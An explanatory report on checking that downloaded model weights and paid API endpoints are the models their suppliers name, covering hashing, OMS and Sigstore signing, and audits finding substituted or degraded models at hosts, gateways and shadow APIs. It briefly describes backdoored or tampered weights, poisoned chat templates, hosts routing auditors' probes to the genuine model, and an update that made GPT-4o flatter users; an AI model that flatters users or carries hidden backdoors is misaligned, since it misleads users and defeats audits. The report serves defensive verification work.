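# Verifying the provenance of third-party AI model weights and API access

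## What does it mean for a model copy or an API to be genuine?

A trained large language model is a set of files. Nearly all of their bulk is the weights, the learned numbers that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. Smaller files hold the architecture, the tokenizer (which cuts text into the units the model works on) and a template for laying out a conversation. Anyone with the files and enough hardware can run the model, and many people get it from someone other than the developer. They download a copy that a stranger uploaded, or pay a company to run the model and return answers through an API, an interface by which one program sends requests to another. Verifying provenance means checking that the copy or service is the model its supplier names. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) divides this into two questions: which model is this, and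 what has anyone done to it since its release?

### The parties

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a new model on Hugging Face, a hub where people share model files. The files are too big for a home computer, so a volunteer uploads a quantized copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. GGUF, a common format for such copies, stores one scale for each small block of weights and a short whole-number code, often four bits long, for each weight in the block (Liu and Tsai, 2026, *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*). The program that runs the model multiplies the scale by the code to get an approximate weight. With a scale of 0.02, a weight of 0.113 becomes code 6 and comes back as 0.12. Rounding billions of weights this way changes nearly all of them, but the model usually remains recognisable.

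A host then loads the copy onto its own machines and sells access. Hosts find customers because running a large model is expensive even when the weights are free. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) cites the official guide for the open-weight model Kimi K2, in which the smallest set-up for long inputs takes 16 data-centre processors. Customers may reach a host through a gateway, which offers many vendors' models through one interface and one bill (*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, 2026). The customer pays for a model by name and receives only text and some metadata that the host or gateway writes itself.

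Outsiders cannot inspect the weight files of a closed-weight model, and some customers buy access to it through a reseller. The least accountable resellers are shadow APIs, which *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines as services that sell indirect access to proprietary models using their own credentials, bypass the developer's regional limits, and do not publish where they send requests. The definition excludes Microsoft's sale of OpenAI models through Azure, because that arrangement is public, and gateways that disclose their routing.

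The two chains give a suspicious customer different references to check against. Anyone with the hardware can run the published open weights and compare the answers. For a closed-weight model, the usual reference is the developer's official endpoint, which the reseller's customers often cannot reach. OpenAI's own API, for example, is not directly accessible from China, Russia or Iran.

### Six claims in one word

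Somewhere along either chain, someone will say that the model is genuine. The word runs together at least six claims:

1. Integrity: the file is unaltered.
2. Origin: it comes from the named developer.
3. Derivation: it derives from the named original in the stated way.
4. Execution: this model produced this answer.
5. Configuration: the model ran with the stated precision, system prompt and settings.
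6. Safety: the model is safe to use.

Any of them can fail while the other five hold.

Integrity is the easiest to check. A hash function computes a short value, the digest, from a file of any size, and changing a single bit of the file changes the digest. If a mirror site corrects a spelling mistake in a release's description file, that file's digest no longer matches, even though the weights and the model's answers are unchanged. IBM's *Signature verification* instructions are this strict, and before checking, users must make sure that nobody has added, removed or modified any file in their copy. A check that covers too few files is a more serious problem. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing only some files, such as the weights, while people keep editing the templates and metadata. An altered template changes what the model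 reads, and a check that covers only the weights will not detect the change.

Confirming a model's origin requires a digital signature. The developer lists the files with their digests and signs the list with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm who signed the list and check that the files still match it. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that covers weights, configuration and tokenizer together.

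Without a signature, users tend to identify a model by its name on the hub. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an author deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the same name again. They re-registered one such name, and Google's Vertex AI platform deployed their replacement instead of the original model. If they had uploaded exact copies of the old files, only the origin would have been false, at least until their next upload. Real impostors usually change the contents too. In May 2026, a repository imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter release, copied its description almost word for word and added a program that fetched password-stealing malware. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, a figure the company thinks the attackers inflated.

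Derivation can fail even when every signature is valid. For example, the volunteer might mean to quantize the developer's March release, but convert the January one by mistake and sign the result. The file is intact, harmless and from the person it names, but it is derived from the wrong release. Liu and Tsai point out that a signature on a quantized file proves who held the key, but not that the file follows faithfully from the developer's weights. Comparing digests doesn't help either. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) notes that any change to the weights breaks the match, so an honest quantized copy fails the comparison just as a dishonest one does. It also notes that the accompanying model card is only as reliable as the distributor who wrote it.

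A host can download the right weights, check the signature, and still run a cheaper model for some requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) treats this partial substitution as the central problem for auditors, because no single response reveals it.

In the spring of 2026, configuration problems affected a developer serving its own models. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces weeks of complaints about its programming tool to three changes, none of them to the weights. One lowered the default amount of reasoning, which Anthropic disclosed to users in the tool. Another was meant to clear old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, making the model seem forgetful. The third added an instruction to keep answers short to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator places ahead of the user's message.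 Anthropic reverted that change after one evaluation showed a 3% drop. Anthropic says its API was unaffected, so a customer using the tool and another using the API could get noticeably different work from the same model on the same day.

A genuine model can still be unsafe. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, and withdrew it within four days. People who used ChatGPT in that time had the genuine model from its developer. Liu and Tsai make a similar point about model files. If the original weights carry hidden harmful behaviour, a faithful conversion reproduces it and will still pass a check of the conversion.

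Proving one claim therefore does little to establish the others, and the claims also concern different things. Integrity, origin and derivation are properties of a file, which doesn't change while someone examines it. Execution and configuration describe a computation that runs on another company's machine and finishes in seconds. A host can publish valid signatures for its files without giving customers any evidence about the answers they received.

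### Why a name is a weak reference

All six claims assume that the model's name refers to one specific thing. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) argues that for hosted systems it usually doesn't. In ordinary software, a security notice applies to stated versions of a program, and a version does not change after release. A request to a hosted model goes to a service that the provider assembles at that moment from weights, system prompts, filters, settings, software and hardware, and the provider can change any of these without changing the model's name.

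They define a resolution r as a mapping from an identifier i, such as a model name, to a system configuration. The resolution is stable over a context C (a period, a region, a group of users) if r(i; c) gives the same configuration for every observation c in C. A claim about a system is "bound" if it rests on an identifier that is stable over the context in which people will use the claim, and "unbound" otherwise. Identifiers in Git, the version-control system, vary in stability. A commit's identifier is a hash of its content, so it can never point to anything else, while a tag stays fixed only by convention and a branch is meant to move.

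A statement like "model M refuses dangerous requests" implies both that the configuration tested refused them and that anyone who uses the name M today reaches that configuration. The first claim can be true while the second is false or unknowable. A researcher who fails to replicate a result then cannot tell whether the original was wrong or the system has changed, and a regulator who certified a model in January cannot tell whether the certificate covers the one sold under the same name in June. The same doubt arises when two hosts offer an open-weight model under the same name.

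Maintenance, staged roll-outs and different policy layers for different countries can all cause this without anyone cheating. Ristea and Mavroudis also consider a provider that changes a system and tunes the new version to match the old one on the questions an auditor is likely to ask. This case differs from ordinary model substitution because the provider regards the new version as the same system.

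To test how stable model names are in practice, they studied OpenAI's system_fingerprint, a field in API responses that is supposed to identify the configuration behind each answer. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values across six model names, always with the same prompt, account and settings. The name gpt-4.1 returned 223 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared in only 7.2% of responses. Dated names, which developers treat as frozen, were little more stable. The most stable of them, gpt-4o-2024-05-13, returned 37 different fingerprints, and the most common appeared in 18.8% of responses.

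The result shows that the field can't reliably identify a system. It is weaker evidence that the systems themselves changed materially. New weights are one of several possible causes of the variety in fingerprints. OpenAI has not published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a large service runs on many machines at once, so some of the variety may reflect only differences in hardware and software builds. The paper defines a name as unstable only when it leads to *materially* different configurations, which a count of fingerprints does not measure. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated, and its newer interface omits it.

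A checkable claim about a model must specify more than its name. Wu and colleagues write an advertised service as C = (m, v, q, φ, E), where m is the model family, v the version, q the numerical precision, φ the settings for generating text, and E the behaviour of the API itself, such as how it formats calls to outside tools. If a host leaves q unstated, a customer who discovers 4-bit weights may be disappointed, but the host has not strictly broken a promise.

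### Three causes of a mismatch

When a copy or service differs from what its supplier stated, the reason may be an honest fault or update, a wish to save money, or an intent to harm.

Accidental faults can look like cheating. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025 while every model name stayed the same. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for a version with a longer input limit. It affected 0.8% of requests at first, but after a routine change in how the company distributed traffic, it affected 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into replies to English questions, and the third, in a compiler, could exclude the most likely next word from consideration. Users sent contradictory reports because they had encountered different bugs or none,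 and Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline.

Cost-saving substitution is possible because customers pay for a model by name. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a host that bills for Llama-3.1-405B, which has 405 billion weights, but runs the 70-billion version or a heavily quantized copy. A host can also substitute on only some requests, balancing the savings against the risk of being caught. Some cases are harder to classify. A host under heavy load may divert requests to a related model to keep the service up, and *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls undeclared quantization the borderline case, since the weights do come from the right model.

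Malicious alteration targets the user. Examples include the fake Privacy Filter and a backdoor that a volunteer plants while quantizing a model. This kind of alteration tends to be harder to detect from outside, because a saboteur may need to change only one file or a few weights, whereas a host that swaps models to save money replaces the whole computation and so changes many answers. Liu and Tsai found that their statistical check for tampering missed a small, targeted edit to a model's weights.

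Tests that examine only the answers cannot distinguish between these causes. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method can show that a service behaves differently from the reference, but not which component changed or whether the change was deliberate. Zhang and colleagues sensibly report a difference in behaviour only as a difference. They describe it as evidence of substitution only when the answers match one particular other model, and even then they make no finding about the seller's intent. The cause still matters when designing a test, because a dishonest host, unlike a bug, may try to recognise an auditor's questions and send only those to the genuine model.

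### What a test can get wrong

At every step, a language model computes a probability for each possible next word and draws one at random, so the same model can answer the same question differently twice. An auditor therefore identifies a model by its output distribution, which is the full set of possible answers and the probability of each. A single answer reveals almost nothing about that distribution, so the auditor has to collect many and test whether they could plausibly have come from the reference model.

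Cai and colleagues formalize the question as a hypothesis test. Let P_spec(y|x) be the probability that the advertised model gives answer y to prompt x, and P_actual(y|x) the same probability for whatever the host actually runs. The test starts from the hypothesis that the two are equal on all the prompts a user might send, and rejects it if the collected answers would be too improbable under that hypothesis. The test can produce a false positive, which flags an honest host, or a false negative, which misses a substitution. Requiring stronger evidence to reject the hypothesis reduces false positives but, for the same number of prompts, increases false negatives.

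Cai and colleagues label equality "honest provider" and inequality "substitution occurred", but this is too simple. *API-TAIL* notes that honest providers do not all serve a model in the same way: they add default system prompts, discourage repetition, or cut off unlikely words. Each of these shifts the distribution without any substitution, so a sufficiently sensitive test of strict equality would flag nearly every provider. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* accordingly calls for an audit that flags a swapped model but ignores an honest change to the sampling settings, which requires deciding in advance which differences count.

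The rarer cheating is, the larger the share of a test's accusations that are false. Suppose that 10 of 100 endpoints substitute models, and that a test misses 20% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. On average, it will flag 8 dishonest endpoints and 4.5 honest ones, so more than a third of its flags will be false. If only 2 of the 100 endpoints substituted models, about three-quarters of the flags would be false.

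## How often do copies and endpoints differ from what they claim to be?

About a third of the endpoints tested in one of the two best-known audits, and nearly half in the other, did not behave like the model they claimed to serve. Both audits used small samples and counted differences of any kind, including faults and unusual settings, so neither figure measures how often sellers cheat. Established hosts of open-weight models pass more often than they fail, while unofficial resellers do much worse.

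### Hosts of open-weight models

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2025) compared 31 endpoints, run by nine hosts in the summer of 2024, with the published weights of four of Meta's Llama models. The researchers asked each endpoint to continue 25 snippets from Wikipedia, about ten times each, and tested whether the answers could plausibly have come from Meta's weights. They also gave the two smaller models coding problems and chat requests. An endpoint failed only if, in at least half of ten repeated tests, its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and the 16-bit version that many hosts run.

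Eleven endpoints failed. Perplexity ran four of them, all it had in the study. Amazon Bedrock ran three, Groq two, and Fireworks and Replicate one each. Azure, Deepinfra and Together passed every test on all four models, and Anyscale's only endpoint also passed. At the time, only Fireworks and Together told customers about optimisations that could change the answers.

Some of the differences were large. By the study's measure of distance, Perplexity's version of the smaller Llama 3 was as far from Meta's weights as another company's model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was. The sample answers suggest a cause other than a swapped model. Given the start of an entry about a book of interviews, Meta's weights produced three quite different continuations, while Perplexity's three all named the same publisher and year. A host using the right weights could produce such similar answers by sampling less randomly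 than the customer requested.

The 20 passes should be read as cautiously as the 11 failures. In simulations on one of the small Llama models, the test always caught one kind of 4-bit rounding but caught 8-bit rounding only 7% of the time, barely more often than it would flag an unmodified model. *API-TAIL* reports that an adapted version of the test, with 200 requests, never detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers. More than 11 endpoints therefore probably deviated in some way, though probably fewer than 11 ran a different model. Liang is also a co-founder of Together, one of the hosts that passed everything. The paper discloses this and states that no host saw the results before publication.

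Those results are now two years old. *API-TAIL*, which the company TokenRhythm published in October 2026, covers a more recent sample of 37 endpoints for two open-weight models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, all reached through the gateway OpenRouter. The company first sorted the endpoints using the hosts' documentation and a short test of whether they obeyed the requested settings. One endpoint lacked a complete test. Of the other 36, ten served the named model in an unusual configuration, some of them openly. These ten used weights at roughly 4-bit precision, documented adding their own system prompt, or ignored the temperature setting, which controls how random the answers are.

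TokenRhythm labelled the remaining 26 endpoints honest and used them to measure false alarms. It had no independent proof that they were honest, but its measurements give the label some support. Its test for partial substitution, with thresholds fixed in advance, flagged each of the 26 in at most 6.9% of simulated audits. The same test caught a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 simulated settings. Heavy substitution at those endpoints therefore looks unlikely. However, one substitute, the previous Qwen release as served by its developer, went undetected almost every time when requests used the default settings.

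### Gateways

A gateway adds a second company, and the customer cannot see how it routes requests. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* covers ten anonymised commercial gateways. The researchers trained one classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the vendors' official APIs. The classifiers used features such as the number and length of reasoning steps and whether the final answer was correct. The researchers then asked each model at each gateway 55 questions, five times each, and counted how many of the 275 answers the classifier attributed to the advertised model.

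For GPT-5, the official API scored 97%. Of the nine gateways offering it, four scored above 90% and three below 50%, with the lowest at 13%. Scores also varied between models on the same gateway. One gateway scored 90% for Gemini 2.5 Pro but 35% for GPT-5, and another scored 94% for GPT-5 but 58% for Claude Sonnet 4. This suggests that the cause often lies in how a gateway obtains or configures a particular model, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the gateway's other models.

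A score of 13% does not mean that 87% of the requests went to another model. The classifiers were accurate on official APIs and did not mistake any of five unfamiliar models for one they knew, but the researchers report no test on an honest host with different settings. A gateway that uses the right model but adds its own system prompt might change the length of the reasoning steps and so get a lower score. The researchers conclude only that some gateways may be sending requests elsewhere.

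They also tested whether a gateway passes on the whole of a long conversation. In a 25-turn exchange, they gave the model an identity and a preference, changed the preference midway, and asked about both at the end. The official GPT-4o answered correctly at every check in all five runs. At one gateway, GPT-4o succeeded in only one run at the second-last turn and two at the last. Either a cheaper model or a gateway that drops old messages to save money could explain this. Another gateway's GPT-4o-mini did better than the official version, succeeding in four of five runs at both final checks, compared with one and two respectively for the official model.

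Two of the ten gateways also charged more for GPT-4o than their published prices implied, one by 7.6% and the other by 62.8%. The remaining eight charged exactly the implied amount. The gateway that overcharged by 62.8% scored 90% on the identity test for GPT-4o, so it was probably serving the real model.

The measurements come from one location at one time. Because the gateways are anonymous, readers also can't tell which have the developers' permission to resell.

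### Shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues, at the German research centre CISPA, studied resellers that lack such permission. They began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Ninety-two of these projects used a language model through an API, and 21 of those called at least one shadow API. The researchers searched GitHub for the shadow APIs' addresses, then for any new addresses that turned up in the results. They identified 17 services used in 187 research papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Four of the services had shut down by the time the newest version of the paper was released.

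The researchers tested three of the 17 shadow services between September and December 2025, chosen because they were popular, open to the public and sold models from all three families in the study. They tested eight models at each service, for a total of 24 pairs of service and model. Their main tool was LLMmap, a fingerprinting program that sends a fixed set of questions and finds which model on a list of 60 gives the most similar answers. It correctly identified the models at all eight official endpoints. In 11 of the 24 shadow pairs (45.83%), the closest match was a different model from the one sold.

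| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | match | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | match |
| GPT-5-mini | match | match | GPT-5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | match | match | match |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | match | match | match |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | match | Gemma-2-9B |
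| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | match | DeepSeek-Chat |

The percentage describes only these 24 pairs. The other 14 services were not tested, so the share of all shadow APIs that are fake could differ. The share of requests that go to the wrong model could also differ, because each pair counts once however many customers use it.

The 11 mismatches also differ in kind. Four look like the familiar fraud, in which the seller substitutes another developer's small open-weight model for the advertised one. Two DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints behaved like DeepSeek's version without step-by-step reasoning, and one DeepSeek-Chat endpoint matched an earlier release. The remaining four matched a newer or larger model than the one the customer had paid for. A seller trying to save money would not normally do that, although service A charged about seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and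 could have afforded to supply the newer version.

The model names in the table may also be wrong. LLMmap matched the endpoints sold as GPT-5 at services A and E to GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion weights, yet their accuracy on competition mathematics was only 2 to 8 percentage points below that of the official GPT-5. A model that small should do far worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can score about as well as the advertised model on standard tests, and their one example is Qwen2.5-7B, which came within two points of GPT-4o-mini on difficult science questions. But it scored only 3% in the mathematics competition, against GPT-4o-mini's 14%, so the example does not explain a near-match in mathematics. It seems more likely that the model behind those two endpoints was not on LLMmap's list, and that the program returned the nearest entry.

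A check of the results with the statistical test that Gao and colleagues developed found a difference from the official model in 11 of the 24 pairs when the prompts were mathematics problems, and in 16 when they were science questions. The failure rate therefore depends partly on the auditor's choice of prompts.

The two tools' error rates were measured on six purpose-built endpoints, three genuine and three serving a known substitute. LLMmap was right 96% of the time, wrongly flagging genuine endpoints in 3% of trials and missing substitutes in 5%. The statistical test was right 88.33% of the time, with 4.67% false alarms and 18.67% misses. At a false-alarm rate of 3%, 24 genuine endpoints would produce fewer than one false flag on average, so ordinary error cannot account for 11 flags. The real error rate may be higher, though, because all three substitutes were models already on LLMmap's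 list.

The most worrying result is that Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its official fingerprint at all three shadow endpoints, passing the identity check, but scored far lower there than at the official endpoint. On MedQA, a set of 1,273 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, the official endpoint answered 83.82% correctly, while the shadow endpoints averaged 36.95%. On a legal reasoning test, the shadow endpoints scored 40 to 43 points below the official one.

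The cause of the fall is unknown, but Zhang and colleagues conjecture that the sellers ran the genuine model and switched off or cut short its reasoning to save money. This can't easily explain the whole fall, because DeepSeek-Chat does not reason before it answers, and its official endpoint still got about 73% of the same medical questions right. The three services also agreed with the official answers at almost the same rate, between 49.57% and 49.65%. They may share a supplier, or something in the audit's set-up may have affected all three equally.

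Gemini 2.5 Pro at service A also passed its identity checks (a fingerprint match and a statistical test on the mathematics problems), but its accuracy on those problems was 40 points below the official model's.

These differences affect research that relies on shadow APIs, including safety research. When the team used a known method to get Gemini 2.5 Flash to comply with harmful requests, its answers scored 0.90 for harmfulness through Google's API and about 0.67 through the shadow APIs. A researcher who used a shadow API would therefore have reported that the model was safer than it was.

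### How relays get cheap access

Across the 24 pairs, price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although a connection could easily go undetected in so small a sample. The three services mostly charged between 70% and 110% of the official price. Other sellers charge far less, using methods described in investigations published in 2026.

*An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Lenhard, 2026) describes the supply chain behind relays, resellers that forward requests to American models, mainly for customers in China. Merchants sell virtual payment cards and accounts registered in bulk. Other operators pool dozens or hundreds of accounts and switch to another when a developer blocks one. The relay adds billing and customer support. It forwards each request using a key from one of the pooled accounts, returns the answer and deducts the price from the customer's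 balance. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays Lenhard tracks charge at least 94% less than the official price. He wrote this for a start-up's blog after working on an AI gateway that suffered from such abuse.

Discounts that large are possible because the sellers often don't pay for the usage themselves. Some register accounts automatically to collect free trials. Others use stolen cards, or dispute the charge after using the service. Sellers can get more from start-up programmes. Google offers AI start-ups up to $350,000 in credits, and Anthropic offers up to $100,000. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes sellers using bots to register fake accounts and pool these credits. The Hacker News reports that a service called Poison Claude openly told customers it pooled accounts with promotional credit from Amazon, and charged 5–15% of the official price. A configuration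 error revealed that it had 872 active users.

The market is large when measured in servers, but the number of businesses or customers behind them is unknown. Markovic (2026), in *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region bans*, reports that the security company Team Cymru confirmed 10,867 relay servers in eight days of scanning data, a count that later passed 80,000. At least some relays do contact the developer, since Team Cymru saw 17 send traffic directly to Anthropic's API, though it couldn't read the contents.

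A relay operator who gets the genuine model for almost nothing has little to gain from substituting a cheaper one until that supply fails. Developers close accounts and credits run out, but the relay's customers have already paid and expect answers. An operator who already switches between accounts automatically could as easily switch to a cheaper model, and most customers would not notice. A reseller without a steady supply of free credit can profit more simply, by charging for an expensive model and running a cheap one. Service A in the CISPA audit charged the same price as OpenAI for GPT-5, but its answers did not match GPT-5's.

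Some sellers have a reason to serve the model they advertise. Okta's *free tokens for sale* notes that a relay can record its customers' prompts and sell them, and can also collect a leading model's answers to train a cheaper model. Those answers would lose much of their value if another model had written them. Okta warns of "bait and switch" but does not report how often it happens. The relay investigations measured supply and prices but did not test which models answered.

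### Faults at the official endpoint

The gateway and shadow API studies both treat the developer's own endpoint as the standard, but Anthropic's 2025 bugs show that this endpoint can also be faulty. If an auditor had sent 200 requests to Claude Sonnet 4, the routing bug would have misdirected one or two at first and about 32 in its worst hour. An auditor who used those answers as the reference might have wrongly blamed a reseller running a working copy.

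Users learned the cause because Anthropic investigated and published it. A host or reseller with a similar fault might not.

### Model files on hubs

For downloaded files, the evidence consists of individual incidents, which aren't enough to calculate a rate. The download count of the fake Privacy Filter is a poor measure of how many victims it had, and Saraf and Balassiano's experiment with a deleted author's name does not show how many such names criminals have taken over.

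To estimate how often copies are mislabeled, an investigator would have to take a random sample from a hub and check whether each copy came from its stated release. Comparing digests would be enough for exact copies, but quantized and fine-tuned copies would require other methods. None of the studies described here attempted such a survey.

None of these audits measured how often commercial hosts substitute a model on only some requests. *API-TAIL* provides a test for this behaviour, but it simulates dishonest hosts by mixing answers from two models. The audits also count endpoints rather than traffic, so they cannot show what share of customers' requests go to the wrong model. A single faulty endpoint at a popular host could affect more people than all 11 mismatches in the CISPA study.

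## How can a downloaded weight file be shown to be the one its developer released?

A developer can sign a list of its files' digests, and anyone who downloads an exact copy can check it against that list with free software. The check catches any change to a listed file. But users have to know whose signature to expect, and most hubs and loading tools don't run the check for them.

### A signed release, step by step

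Suppose a fictional developer, Alder, releases a model as six files. Alder runs each file through SHA-256, a standard hash function with a 256-bit output, and writes the outputs, called digests, into a list called a manifest. The digests below are also fictional and include only the first eight of 64 characters.

| File | Digest |
|---|---|
| weights-1.safetensors | 7c1e90ab |
| weights-2.safetensors | e25d118f |
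| weights-3.safetensors | 09b7f4c2 |
| config.json | a4410d6e |
| tokenizer.json | 31fc8257 |
| chat_template.jinja | 5f02c6d1 |

Alder signs the manifest with its private key, then uploads the manifest and signature in one small file beside the model.

A user who downloads the release also needs Alder's public key. The verification program uses the key to check the signature on the manifest and hashes the six files on the user's disk. The release passes if the signature is valid, the folder holds exactly the files that the manifest lists, and each file's hash matches the digest listed for it.

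CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from an industry coalition on AI security, recommends a single signed manifest instead of a separate signature for each file, partly so that users don't have to fetch and check many signatures. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) adds that separate signatures don't show that the files belong together. If Alder had signed each file separately, someone could combine its new weights with its old tokenizer, and every signature would still be valid.

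Suppose a mirror site changes one byte of the chat template. About half the bits of the file's digest flip, so 5f02c6d1 might become b9e47a30, and verification fails even though the weights are intact. To hide the change, the mirror would have to find another template with the original digest, which would take about 2^256 guesses, or put the new digest in the manifest, which would invalidate Alder's signature.

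Deleting a file from a signed model also makes the signature check fail. Red Hat demonstrates this by signing a copy of IBM's Granite 3.2 model, deleting its configuration file and repeating the check, which returns a signature mismatch.

An added file can do harm even though all six digests remain correct, because a loading program may read or run other files it finds in the folder. A strict check therefore rejects any file that the manifest doesn't list. NVIDIA uses the same signature format for "agent skills", add-ons for AI agents. In its instructions, NVIDIA includes an option to allow unsigned extra files but recommends the strict check for production unless there is a documented reason to relax it.

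Suppose Alder itself leaves the chat template out of the manifest because it expects to keep revising it. A strict check will then reject every genuine download because the template is unsigned. If users respond by telling the program to ignore the template, the check will pass no matter what the template contains. Some omissions are harmless, such as the two version-control items that IBM's verification command skips, but omitting a template is riskier. According to *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*, signing the whole release and verifying it when the model runs would prevent the template attack it studied, but open hubs rarely do this.

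### Digests on the download page

Alder could skip the signature and print the six digests on its download page. Users could then detect a corrupted download, and they could also detect a dishonest mirror if they took the digests from Alder's own page.

A digest published on the model's page does not help if an attacker controls that page. The attacker could replace a weight shard and publish the new file's digest, and a user who checked the file against it would find a match and install the attacker's file. An unsigned manifest in the same repository has the same problem, because anyone who can replace the model can also replace the manifest.

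A digest is more useful if the user obtained it earlier or from somewhere else. An organisation that has tested a release can record its digest and refuse any later download that differs, a practice called pinning. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) proposes this for KServe, an open-source platform for running models on clusters of servers. Such platforms often download the model again each time they start another copy of it, from a location whose contents can change, so a genuine release could be replaced between downloads. Pinning would detect the replacement, but it would not show that the copy the organisation tested had come from Alder.

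### The OpenSSF format

The industry has mostly settled on the OpenSSF Model Signing format (OMS) for packaging signed manifests. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing software in April 2025 and formalised the format that June. An OMS signature is a single file with several layers.

The innermost layer of the signature file is the manifest, which the software writes as an in-toto statement. In-toto is an existing format for claims about software, and each statement has a label that identifies the kind of claim. An envelope holds the statement and its signature together so that nobody has to keep track of two files. The outer layer, a Sigstore bundle, adds what is needed to check the signature, such as a public key or a certificate. The signature file is separate from the model, so developers don't have to modify their weights or wait for each file format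 to support signing.

*Introduction to sigstore's model signing tool*, by hsiangjenli, describes how the tool verifies a model. It opens the bundle, checks the signature on the envelope, extracts the list of digests, hashes the local files, and compares the results with the list. Finally, it checks one overall digest for the whole release.

OMS supports three kinds of signing key, the simplest of which is a bare key. Alder generates a key pair, publishes the public half, and keeps the private half, perhaps inside a hardware device that never exports it. A bare key has no name attached, so users need another source to confirm that it belongs to Alder.

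Alder can instead use a certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular name. Users who trust the authority don't need to obtain every developer's key separately. A developer can also issue its own certificate, but users then have to establish that the certificate is the developer's, just as they would with a bare key.

The third option, Sigstore, is an open-source signing service that replaces the long-term key with a login. Google, NVIDIA and the other companies behind the project recommend it as the default.

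### What Sigstore's public log adds

To sign with Sigstore, an Alder employee or an automated release script logs in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft, which confirms the account's identity. Sigstore's certificate authority then issues a certificate that binds this identity to a new public key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes a certificate that lasts only long enough to sign one model. Alder signs the manifest with the matching private key, and Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log called Rekor. Alder doesn't need the private key after that, so it needn't store the key, and a thief gains little by finding it.

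Software normally rejects a signature once its certificate has expired. But the log entry's timestamp shows that Alder signed while the certificate was still valid, so users can still verify the release long afterwards.

Rekor is append-only, meaning that its operators can't alter or remove old entries without detection. It arranges the entries in a Merkle tree by hashing them in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until a single root digest covers the whole log. To prove that Alder's entry is in the log, Rekor supplies the neighbouring digests along the path from that entry to the root, and the verifier uses them to recompute the root. This takes about log₂ n digests for n entries, or about 30 for a billion. The bundle contains this proof, so Alder's users don't have to download the log.

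If a rogue employee signs a doctored model, or a thief takes over Alder's release account, users who check the signature will accept the result, and the signature alone won't alert Alder. With Sigstore, the users' check also requires a log entry, so the attacker has to leave a public record that Alder can find by searching the log for its own identity. This works only if someone checks the log. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) advises signers to monitor it, and mentions an automatic monitor that was still under development.

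The log makes it hard to keep a second signed version secret. But if someone has used Alder's identity to sign both a genuine and a doctored release, both have valid entries, and a user who receives the doctored one will see nothing wrong. Google therefore seems to claim too much in its announcement of version 1.0, where it argues that the log makes "split-view" attacks impossible, so that every user gets exactly the same model.

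The log also doesn't show where a user got the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads one signed package to two registries, the signatures are identical. The paper treats this as a gap because a company may care which registry its software came from. For someone checking a model, it is mostly an advantage, because a copy from an unfamiliar mirror can pass the same check as one from Alder's own page.

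### Who signed a model and how it was made

Alder's signature shows that Alder vouched for the six files, but not how Alder made them. If the model acquired a backdoor during training, the signed files would contain it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how software was built. A build service that follows it produces a signed provenance statement that lists the inputs and describes the process. Google proposed using SLSA for models by treating training as a build and the training data as one of its inputs. CoSAI distinguishes an integrity claim, in which identity A attests that model X has a certain digest, from a provenance claim, in which A attests that process P produced X from inputs I.

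The difference matters if, for example, an intruder replaces Alder's third shard after training ends but before Alder signs the release. The manifest will contain the replacement's digest, and every user's check will pass. A provenance statement from the training system would contain the original shard's digest, so anyone who compared the two digests could see that the shard had changed. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as soon as the model exists and again at publication. NVIDIA signs its models just before publishing them, so its signatures cannot reveal changes made between training and signing.

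Provenance records would also help after an accident. Google notes that if researchers found a flaw in a training framework, developers could search the records for the models that need retraining.

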